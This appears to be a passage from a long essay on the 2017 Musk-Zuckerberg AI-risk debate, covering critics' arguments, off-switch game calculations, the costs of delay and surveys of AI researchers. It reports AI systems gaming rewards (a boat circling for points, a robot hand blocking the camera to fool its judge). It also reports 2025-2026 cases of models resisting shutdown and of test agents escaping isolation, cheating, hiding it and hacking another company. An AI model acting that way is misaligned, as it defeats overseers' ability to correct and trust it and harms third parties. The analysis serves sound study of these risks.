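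Pinker discusses the Midas problem and calls scenarios such as an AI that floods a town to keep a reservoir at the right level "self-refuting". He argues that they require humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and an AI clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He considers balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions to be part of intelligence, not separate features that an engineer might forget to add.

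Pinker's point about stupidity confuses understanding an intention with acting on it. People know that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise know what its makers meant and still pursue the objective they actually gave it. Pinker was right about something important, though, because today's language models usually interpret requests sensibly and rarely take them with disastrous literalness, which makes the crudest Midas stories look dated. The remaining question is whether a system that understands what people want will reliably do it.

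He bases his point about testing on history. Rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, because engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. This is a good reason to expect that people will make ordinary AI products safer. But the method would not help with an accident that left no one to learn from it, and the dispute is about whether AI could cause one.

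Pinker also argued that without human cooperation a hostile AI would be an "impotent brain in a vat", and that the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer is "Don't build one." Nobody has decided to build such a computer. But in 2026 companies routinely give AI systems access to the internet, to bank accounts and to their own software, because that makes the systems useful, and this access gives them many ways to affect the outside world.

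In February 2018 Pinker also accused Musk of hypocrisy, saying on a podcast that Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the threat. *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker* (Schilling, 2018) quotes Musk's reply that Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car, and general AI with a million times more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". Musk was right about the difference, though the figure of a million seems to be a guess. His phrase about the utility function is one of the few places where he named goals as the source of the danger.

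### Whether AI is a distraction

Two other critics thought the discussion drew attention away from more ordinary dangers. In *The Myth Of AI*, the essay that started the Edge discussion, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) imagines cheap 3D-printed drones that fly around killing people. In one version teenagers or terrorists send them out, and in another an AI does. Lanier sees no important difference between the two. He argues that the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, so society should control the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm.

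This is sensible for drones, since banning them would help in both cases. It works less well for a machine that can choose its means. Teenagers who lose their drones may give up, but a very capable machine would look for another route, such as hacking, money or persuasion. Society can't remove every means the machine could use, because those means include other people.

Dixon thought Kaku's step from AlphaGo to the Terminator was "a leap of faith" and, like Brooks, distrusted the word "learning". He worried that nobody can predict how or when such a system will fail, and that people were putting these systems in charge of things that lives depend on. Russell would have agreed with much of this, since he thought researchers would have to solve the alignment problem even for fairly unintelligent systems.

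### Kaku's chip and the off-switch game

Kaku's remedy raises a difficulty even if one accepts his account of the danger. A chip that looks for murderous thoughts would miss a machine that harms people only as a side effect of pursuing its goal. The chip would have to recognise harmful plans, which would require somebody to be able to read them. Metz reports that even Zuckerberg told Congress in April 2018 that many AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand".

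The other difficulty is that the machine might remove the chip. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), including Russell, worked out when a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone. In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing human control, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is not sure what that is.

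Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human knows which it is and chooses correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting, because the human stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, the robot never does worse by leaving the switch alone, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could either help or harm. This is because the human's decision provides information, and information gained without any loss cannot lower the expected value of a choice.

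The advantage of asking disappears when the robot is certain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and asking are both worth +10, and the slightest chance that the human will press the switch by mistake makes asking worse than acting. But a robot can be certain and wrong, and that is when people most need the switch. Even a robot that knows exactly what its owner values may lack some fact that the owner has, and go ahead with something she knows to be disastrous.

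Human error has a similar effect. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of waiting is then

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This falls below 4, the value of acting at once, when e is more than one-third. A more confident robot will bypass the human at a much lower error rate. If it puts the chance of a good action at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so an error rate of 2% is enough.

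Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human lets an action of value U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how unreliable she is. With β = 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.4. With β = 20, waiting is worth about 3.9, and the robot does better by acting. Sometimes a robot should act without deferring to the human, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

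Making the robot very uncertain does not solve the problem. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too unsure of what people want will keep deferring to them and be too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which has the human send the robot signals about her preferences, finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper does not claim that uncertainty is enough, so the two results are compatible.

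Kaku's chip takes the place of the human in this game. A robot that cared about people's interests would have good reason to keep the chip if it fired only at harmful actions, but a confident one would have a reason to remove it if it also fired at harmless plans. A robot with some other goal, such as fetching coffee, would treat the chip as an obstacle however accurate it was. The game assumes that the robot is trying to do what is good for the human, so it doesn't solve the problem of giving it that aim. Kaku could still say that engineers should put the chip where the robot can't reach it. That might work for a robot about as clever as a monkey, but it is much less convincing for a machine that is better at engineering than the people who installed the chip.

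### The experiments of 2016 and 2017

Most of this was theory, but researchers had begun to produce small examples of goals going wrong. The best known is OpenAI's boat-racing program, published in December 2016. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing, and the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there. It never finished the race, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players. Nothing in the program was self-aware or hostile, and its behavior was an example of Russell's first problem.

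In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried letting a program learn its goal from people instead of having programmers specify it. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip in which the program behaved better. A second neural network learned to predict these choices, and the program trained to get high scores from that network. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip.

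A simulated robot hand trained with this method was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, it learned to put itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked to the human judge as if it was grasping the ball. The program had learned to do what people approved of, which was not quite what they wanted. Companies later trained chatbots using methods derived from this one, so the gap between approval and good behaviour is now a practical concern for them.

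DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* followed in November 2017 with eight tiny worlds made of squares, like simplified board games. In each, the program receives a reward, but the researchers also keep a hidden score for what they care about. In one world the program has to move a box out of its way, and the hidden score drops if it pushes the box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Another has an interruption that stops the program and a button that disables the interruption. The researchers tried two standard learning programs of the time, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily.

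These experiments prove that the failures can happen, which some people had doubted, but they provide little evidence of how often. In several of the gridworlds, the reward leaves out something the researchers care about, so a program that learned only from the reward was unlikely to do well except by luck. The boat is better evidence of how often such failures happen, because nobody had set out to cause one.

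### Systems that exceeded their instructions in 2025 and 2026

Much more realistic evidence came in June 2025, when Anthropic published tests of language models in simulated workplaces. The models sometimes broke laws and disobeyed direct commands to avoid being shut down or replaced, in some cases even when a person would have died as a result. No engineer had programmed them to protect themselves. This is roughly what Omohundro's argument predicts, and it counts against LeCun's confidence that such behaviour would appear only if somebody built it in. But the models may instead have been imitating the human writing they learned from, in which people and fictional robots alike fight to stay alive. The researchers had also designed the situations to leave the models few good options.

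Something similar happened outside a simulation between May and July 2026, when OpenAI was testing software agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment meant to be isolated. Some of the tasks were faulty and could only be done by cheating. Agents found unexpected ways to message one another, coordinated their work and got onto the internet, and some cheated and tried to hide it. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own agents were responsible. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

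This resembles the boat race, but with far more capable systems and a real victim. It fits the argument from goals much better than it fits Kaku's account, because self-awareness and murderous thoughts aren't needed to explain why the agents went after the scoring system. It also counts against Pinker's assumption that engineers will test a system safely before they give it any power, because here the test itself caused the harm.

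It is still a long way from human extinction. The agents were after something narrow, the harm was limited, and people discovered it and could stop it. Breaking into one company's computers requires much less than permanently defeating everyone who would try to stop a machine, and none of these cases shows a system keeping its own goal for months or acquiring resources that people could not take back. Faulty tasks and weak isolation were also partly to blame, and engineers can fix both. LeCun could reasonably say that engineering works this way, with people studying what breaks and making the next version better. But that will continue to work only if people can notice and survive the failures, and OpenAI did not notice this one until after the attack.

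## The case that AI is mainly an opportunity

If engineers stopped building AI systems until they could rule out accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, they would delay whatever good those systems could do. Zuckerberg thought this delay would be harmful enough to make the doomsday talk irresponsible.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denied the benefits of AI. The participants disagreed about whether those benefits were a reason to play down the danger. In their 2014 newspaper article, Hawking, Tegmark and their co-authors put ending war, disease and poverty high on the list of what AI might help people achieve. In a 2016 speech in Cambridge, Hawking added that it might help repair some of the damage industry has done to nature. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* discusses how AI could save lives on the roads and in hospitals. Kaku thought Zuckerberg was right about the near future and Musk about the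 distant one.

### Zuckerberg's argument

Zuckerberg made his case in a few sentences during the backyard broadcast of 23 July 2017. Shead, in *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI*, reports him saying that AI would drive cars more safely than people do, and that it was already helping to diagnose illnesses and match people with the right drugs. Moscaritolo (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk Trade Jabs Over AI*, adds that he expected AI to improve people's lives in many ways within five to ten years. He said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis, and that he did not see how some of them could do that "in good conscience".

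Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI will prevent many road deaths and improve medical diagnosis.
2. Slowing the development of AI would delay those gains, and people would die in the meantime.
3. Warnings of doom slow the development of AI.
4. The warnings do too little good to make up for those deaths.
5. Spreading them is therefore irresponsible.

Zuckerberg never stated step 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A fire drill also takes up working time, but nobody calls it irresponsible if fires are likely enough. Zuckerberg was not against all caution. Lui reports him saying that people need to be careful about what they build and how others will use it.

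The evidence for step 3 was thin. In September 2017, two months after Musk's speech to the governors, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to let companies put many more driverless cars on the road, though it never became law. Accidents slowed the industry far more than warnings did. Uber suspended its road tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. People who wanted the benefits soon therefore had good reason to want more care.

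### Gates, Schmidt and Kurzweil

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, is hard to assign to a side. In March 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reported that he agreed with Musk and Hawking about AI. In September 2017, he gave a joint interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to *WSJ. Magazine*, and headlines described him as disagreeing with Musk. VentureBeat (2017) quoted him as saying that the control problem "isn't something that people should feel is imminent", and that people should neither panic nor "blithely ignore" it. He could agree with Musk that the danger was real and still think it was far off.

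Nadella was more confident. He said that engineers make many design decisions even in a system that learns by itself, that they can be accountable for those decisions, and that "Control is a choice." OpenAI's boat-racing program complicates his claim, because its designers made every decision about the reward and still did not get the behaviour they wanted.

Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, came closest to Zuckerberg's view. *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt* (Hackett, 2017) reports that at a San Francisco security conference in February 2017, he said robot uprisings raised important philosophical questions, "but ones that we're not facing right now". He put general AI decades away and staked his reputation on improvements in road safety and medical diagnosis being the real story of the next five years. In the same talk, he admitted that he had been completely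 wrong about AI before, when he expected machine learning neither to scale up nor to become more flexible, so his estimate for general AI deserves some caution. His timeline a year later was not very reassuring. According to The Washington Times (2018), he told an audience in Munich that the death scenarios from films were "one to two decades away", or between 2028 and 2038, and that people should worry about them "in a while".

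Kurzweil had thought about the danger for longer than any of them. In early November 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he described going through three stages: delight at the chance to overcome poverty and disease, alarm at risks that might be existential, and finally the view that people have a "moral imperative" to continue. He thought people should guide the technology rather than ban it or slow it down.

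Kurzweil argued mainly from history. Lev-Ram (2017), in *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, quotes him as saying that, judging by history, "we're being helped more than we're being hurt". He also liked to cite a poll of 24,000 people in 26 countries, in which 90% thought world poverty had got worse and only 1% knew it had fallen by half or more. This is a good answer to people who think technology has made life worse, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because anyone who can look back on history belongs to a species that has survived so far.

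Kurzweil's model for guiding a technology was the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. He said that since then the abuse of biotechnology had harmed nobody, by accident or on purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the death in 1999 of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene-therapy trial. Asilomar also partly undermines Kurzweil's advice against slowing down, because the scientists who called the conference had first asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments until they could agree on rules. The pause lasted months and did not prevent the medical benefits.

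### Driverless cars, then and now

The World Health Organization (WHO) put road deaths at 1.25 million a year in its 2015 report, according to Global Highways' *World road safety status hits plateau* (2016), and at 1.35 million in its next report, according to Global Highways' *Concern at worsening road safety worldwide* (2019). US investigators had found that the driver was the last link in the chain of events before about 94% of crashes. Optimists took this to mean that software could prevent nearly all of them, though software can make its own mistakes even if it never drinks or falls asleep.

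In 2017 nobody could know whether driverless cars were safer than people, because nobody had driven them far enough. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet covers n miles without a death. If its true death rate were r per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be e^(−rn). For that chance to fall to 5%, rn has to be about 3, so ruling out a rate as bad as the human one takes

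n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Researchers at the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016. By November 2017 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, had driven about 4 million miles on public roads, nearly all of them with a person ready to take over. Zuckerberg's claim that the cars were going to be safer was a forecast.

RAND also published the best argument for his impatience. In November 2017, its researchers compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, partly because driverless cars improve faster once they are on the road. The argument applies only to cars that are already safer than human drivers, and in 2017 no one had shown that any were.

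There is now decent evidence that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's researchers counted its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, and compared them with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The company produced the comparison itself, and the human crash rate is an estimate, but the differences are too big to dismiss on those grounds. The distance was too short to show anything about deaths, since human drivers would have caused fewer than one in that many miles.

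Driverless cars have so far done little to reduce the world's death toll. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in the summer of 2025. Even if its cars had prevented every death that human drivers would have caused over that distance, they would have saved about one life.

Roads have become safer for reasons other than driverless cars. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) reports 1.16 million deaths in 2025, with a death rate 21% lower than in 2011. AP's *Road deaths have declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (2026) notes that poorer countries have seen little of the improvement. Those countries will probably also be the last to get robotaxis. More than half of the dead are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, according to WHO's *Global status report on road safety 2023* (2023), and driverless cars cannot prevent deaths in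 crashes that involve no car, such as when a motorcyclist hits a tree.

Enthusiasm can also do harm. In March 2018 a European road-safety body warned that the publicity around autonomous vehicles might hold back other safety measures, Global Highways reported. If governments put off building crossings and enforcing speed limits because they expect the cars to make roads safe, people will die as a result.

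### Diagnosis, then and now

The best evidence for the medical half of Zuckerberg's case was a skin-cancer classifier that Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford University published in *Nature* in early 2017. They took a Google neural network trained to recognise everyday objects in about 1.28 million photographs and trained it further on 129,450 skin images covering 2,032 diseases, far more than earlier researchers had used.

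Then they compared it with 21 dermatologists on images for which a biopsy had settled the diagnosis. The doctors had to say whether they would biopsy or treat the growth, or reassure the patient. One test mixed common skin cancers with harmless growths, and the others mixed melanomas, the deadliest kind, with ordinary moles.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers correctly identified as cancer, and specificity is the share of harmless growths correctly identified as harmless. The program gave each image a probability of cancer, so the researchers could raise one score while lowering the other by changing the threshold for calling a growth cancer. When the program's sensitivity was set to match a dermatologist's, its specificity was usually higher. Given a random cancer and a random harmless growth, the program gave the cancer the higher probability 96% of the time in the test on common cancers,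 and 91% to 94% of the time for melanomas.

This result on photographs was impressive, but diagnosing patients is different. A dermatologist can touch a growth and ask how long it has been there. Most spots seen in a clinic are also harmless, which makes a flagged spot less likely to be cancer. If 10 spots in 1,000 are cancers, a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch 9 of them but also flag 99 harmless spots, so only one flagged spot in twelve would be cancer.

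Some of the Stanford researchers later reported that their program was also more likely to label a growth malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors tend to measure the growths that worry them. In 2022 another Stanford group tested three networks, one of them trained on the same data, on images with many more dark-skinned patients. All three did much worse than their published results had suggested, especially on dark skin.

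Unlike the skin classifier, AI for breast screening has now been tested in a large trial on patients, with more than 100,000 Swedish women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. For the other half, a program sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas, and one radiologist read most scans while two read the riskiest. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with no significant rise in false alarms and 44% less reading. Detecting more cancers doesn't help patients if the extra ones would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The program clearly saved work and probably did no harm, but the trial has not shown that it saves lives.

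AI has done more for medical research. AlphaFold, a program from Hassabis's company DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequence. Determining the shape of a single protein used to take months or years of laboratory work. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Nobody can yet measure how many patients it will help.

Schmidt's five years ended in February 2022. By then, American road deaths had risen from about 37,000 in 2017 to about 43,000 in 2021, and AI diagnosis was still mostly limited to promising studies. Zuckerberg's forecast, which runs to 2027 at the latest, looks better because both of his examples now work, though on a small scale. Repeated technical problems have delayed them far more than anything Musk said.

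### What a year's delay would cost

To see how much risk would justify slowing down, take the version of Zuckerberg's argument most favourable to him. Assume that AI would prevent every road death in the world, about 1.3 million a year, and that a policy of caution delays this by one year. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, and extinction would kill all of them. Counting only those people, the delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by

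1.3 million / 7.5 billion ≈ 0.00017

or about 0.017 percentage points. That is one chance in roughly 5,800.

Whether a year of delay could achieve this depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

| Chance of extinction from AI without the delay | Share of that risk the year must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.01% | Impossible: removing all of it would not be enough |

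Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand should side with Zuckerberg, but someone who puts it at 1% need only believe that a year of safety work would remove about a sixtieth of it to disagree with him. The two men could therefore have reached opposite conclusions while agreeing about the value of human life and about self-driving cars.

Several of the assumptions overstate the harm from delay. AI will not prevent every road death, and crossings, helmets and speed limits would prevent some without it. Slow adoption changes the estimate less. If self-driving cars took thirty years to spread, a year's delay would shift the whole process by a year, and the total loss would still be one full year of the final benefit, spread over the thirty years.

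Other assumptions in the calculation make delay look better than it is. The calculation leaves out AI's possible medical benefits. About 62 million people die each year, and if AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, the break-even point rises to about 0.08 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that a pause reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. For example, the work might move to less scrupulous developers, or people might pause too early, decide the pause had been pointless, and refuse to pause again when it mattered.

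The paper also extends the case for speed much further than Zuckerberg did, by counting the benefits of superintelligence itself. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a friendly superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

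(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. He compares the choice to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

The threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold under the same formula would be 33%. Bostrom does not recommend a launch at 97%, because waiting can make the launch safer and because most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now. In his fuller models, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years, and is often a short pause after the system is built but before it is widely used.

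The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who names Bostrom as one of the greatest influences on his views about AI, found Bostrom's paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and does not mention people's consent. He argues that most people would never accept such odds in return for a thousand-year life, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom concedes in a preface that he left out important factors, including how the matter looks to someone who mainly wants to reduce existential risk.

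### If future people count

Bostrom himself had written the best-known argument for that other view in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". The paper begins with an apparent case for haste. The stars are burning up energy that could support enormous numbers of happy lives, so an astronomical amount of possible good is lost every year until people settle the universe.

But he then argues that, for someone who wants the most good in total, speed hardly matters compared with safety. A civilisation that spread through the galaxies could last for billions of years. If it lasts a billion, starting a year late loses one billionth of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 0.01 × 1 billion years, or 10 million years.

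The argument does not depend on humanity settling other galaxies. With the 10^16 future lives on Earth from Bostrom's later paper, a year's delay that led to 1.3 million deaths would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it reduced the risk by about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is less than a millionth of the reduction needed when only people now alive are counted.

Someone who thinks that morality concerns only people who exist, and that nobody is wronged by never being born, can reject Bostrom's calculation. Others will distrust any argument in which a one-in-a-billion change in risk outweighs a million certain deaths, particularly since nobody can measure such a change. The argument also supports only a temporary delay, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe too.

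These doubts matter less to the 2017 dispute than they seem to. Even if only living people count, caution that removed a small part of a 1% extinction risk would save more lives in expectation than preventing the road deaths Zuckerberg cited. Whether future lives count changes the answer only when the risk is tiny or the benefits are as large as those Bostrom imagined in 2026.

### Whether anyone could slow one kind of AI and not the other

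All of these calculations assume that a slowdown would apply to the whole of AI. The most obvious objection to Zuckerberg is that it need not, because his examples were narrow AI and Musk feared superintelligence. A program's ability to find melanomas is no evidence that a machine that outthinks humanity would be safe, just as the usefulness of X-rays is no evidence that hydrogen bombs are safe.

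Zuckerberg could have replied that restrictions aimed at superintelligence might also restrict useful products, because both depend on the same research. Esteva's medical classifier was adapted from a general image recogniser, and the same few companies, methods and chips were behind self-driving cars, Go programs and chatbots. In 2017 nobody knew which line of work would lead to dangerous machines, so legislators would have had to guess which to restrict. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes rules that slow down useful applications without addressing the real risk.

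The reply works against vague rules but is weak against precise ones. A limit on the largest and most general systems would hardly affect a program that reads mammograms, which needs a tiny fraction of the computing. It would affect general-purpose models, which many people now hope will produce the next medical advances, so the promising systems and the worrying ones overlap more than they did in 2017. Zuckerberg chose the wrong examples for his argument and would have done better to defend the kind of AI that Musk feared.

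## What AI researchers believed, and who counted as an expert

Whether Musk or Zuckerberg was right about delay depends largely on how likely AI is to cause extinction, and neither man gave a number. But people on both sides claimed that those who understood AI best agreed with them, and by 2017 AI researchers had given their views in several surveys.

### The 2016 survey

The most widely quoted survey appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 352 of them (21%) answered. The paper came out in May 2017, two months before Musk and Zuckerberg quarrelled.

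The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The average of the individual forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Respondents disagreed widely. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America.

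Few respondents expected an intelligence explosion soon after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at everything within two years of HLMI. Asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, 29% thought it likely or quite likely, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

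The researchers also asked what HLMI would do to humanity in the long run. The median chances were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". These add up to 80% because each median was calculated separately. The last figure, which became famous, means that half the respondents gave 5% or more. If 5% were the true chance of extinction, a year's delay would save more lives than the road deaths it caused as long as it removed more than about a third of one per cent of that risk.

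Three questions dealt with Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with the wrong objective would be dangerous. Of those asked, 70% said the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, though only 5% put it among the most important in the field, and 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems. These answers are compatible, because a problem can matter a great deal and still be too far off to work on usefully. Ng, who compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars, could have given both. The answers therefore depend partly on when respondents expected such machines to arrive, and those forecasts turned out to be fragile.

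### What the wording did

Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents instead when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the survey's estimate was 122 years for occupations and 45 years for tasks.

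The forecast for AI research has the same problem. Respondents expected that the job of AI researcher would not become automatable for 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, even though machines that do every task better than people would also do AI research better.

Forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, and others for the chance that it would exist in a given number of years, such as 50. Both questions measure the same belief, but people who had to name a year gave earlier dates. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that asking for a year made forecasts 57% shorter. Grace and colleagues averaged the results from the two forms because nobody knows which is more accurate.

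The survey therefore leaves unclear whether machine-learning researchers expected machines to outdo them in the 2060s or the 2130s. It shows that the typical respondent neither expected such machines within a few years nor thought them impossible.

Answers to the question about extinction seem more robust, at least to small changes in the question. In the 2023 round of the survey, three versions of it produced medians of 5% or 10%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objected to the whole approach, arguing that asking about extinction already promotes the idea that AI threatens it, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When a later survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a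 techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports. However, a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about a present problem such as fake news.

Small percentages are also doubtful, because someone who is not used to probabilities may write 5% for "very unlikely" when 0.01% would be closer to what he believes. Using 0.01% in the calculation about delay would move him from Musk's side to Zuckerberg's.

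### The four-fifths who did not answer

People who worried about AI may have been keener to fill in the survey. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had led the 2017 work on training programs from human comparisons, showed how much this could matter in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 round. About 40% of respondents had given extinction or something similar a chance of at least 10%. Suppose that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others. If a share p of all researchers is worried, their share of the answers is

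3p / (3p + 1 − p)

This equals 40% when p is about 18%, so the survey would have overstated the share of worried researchers by roughly a factor of two. On the same assumption, the half of the 2016 respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5% would represent only a quarter of the field.

The factor of three is Christiano's illustration, not a measurement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme case of self-selection. It asked attendees at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question, and their median answer before the event was about 50%.

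Nobody can rule out such a bias, but the survey's organisers made it less likely by paying respondents and not mentioning the survey's content in the invitation. In *FAQ*, a defence of the method, Grace adds that 95% of people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%. Such people are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction.

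This answers the charge of bias, but if people who have hardly considered the matter give the same number as everyone else, that number may reflect a general impression more than any knowledge of AI. In 2016 a third of respondents had given little or very little thought to when HLMI would arrive.

The 2016 paper also slightly understates how much the people who answered differed from those who did not. It calls the differences "small", but non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, which suggests that a more representative sample would have given similar dates. The paper reports no such check for the question about extremely bad outcomes.

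### One paper, two headlines

With results like these, both camps could quote the same survey accurately.

| Subject | A worried reader could quote | A sceptic could quote |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 50% chance of HLMI in 45 years | 50% chance of full automation in 122 years |
| Explosion | 10% chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of HLMI | Half thought the explosion argument unlikely to be correct |
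| Outcome | 5% chance of something as bad as extinction | Good outcomes much more likely than bad ones |
| Russell's problem | 70% called it at least moderately important | 63% thought work on it less valuable than other work |
| Safety research | 48% wanted society to give it more priority | Most did not ask for more |

The outcome figures support worry more than scepticism. Sceptics are right that researchers expected AI to be good for humanity, but a passenger could also expect to enjoy a flight and still worry on hearing that it has a 5% chance of crashing. The survey's findings on timing and on what to do in 2016 support the sceptics at least as much as the worried.

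### Müller and Bostrom, and Walsh

Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the earlier, widely debated poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, using answers they collected in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI more modestly, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

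Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom hosted in Oxford. Unlike most AI researchers, they were committed to building general intelligence. Only 29 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. On average, the Oxford group gave an existential catastrophe a 24% chance, and the most cited authors gave it 8%. The two groups were closer on timing, with medians of 2040 and 2050 respectively.

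Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, thought that Müller and Bostrom had asked too many enthusiasts. In January and February 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences, 101 robotics researchers, and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reports the median dates:

| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
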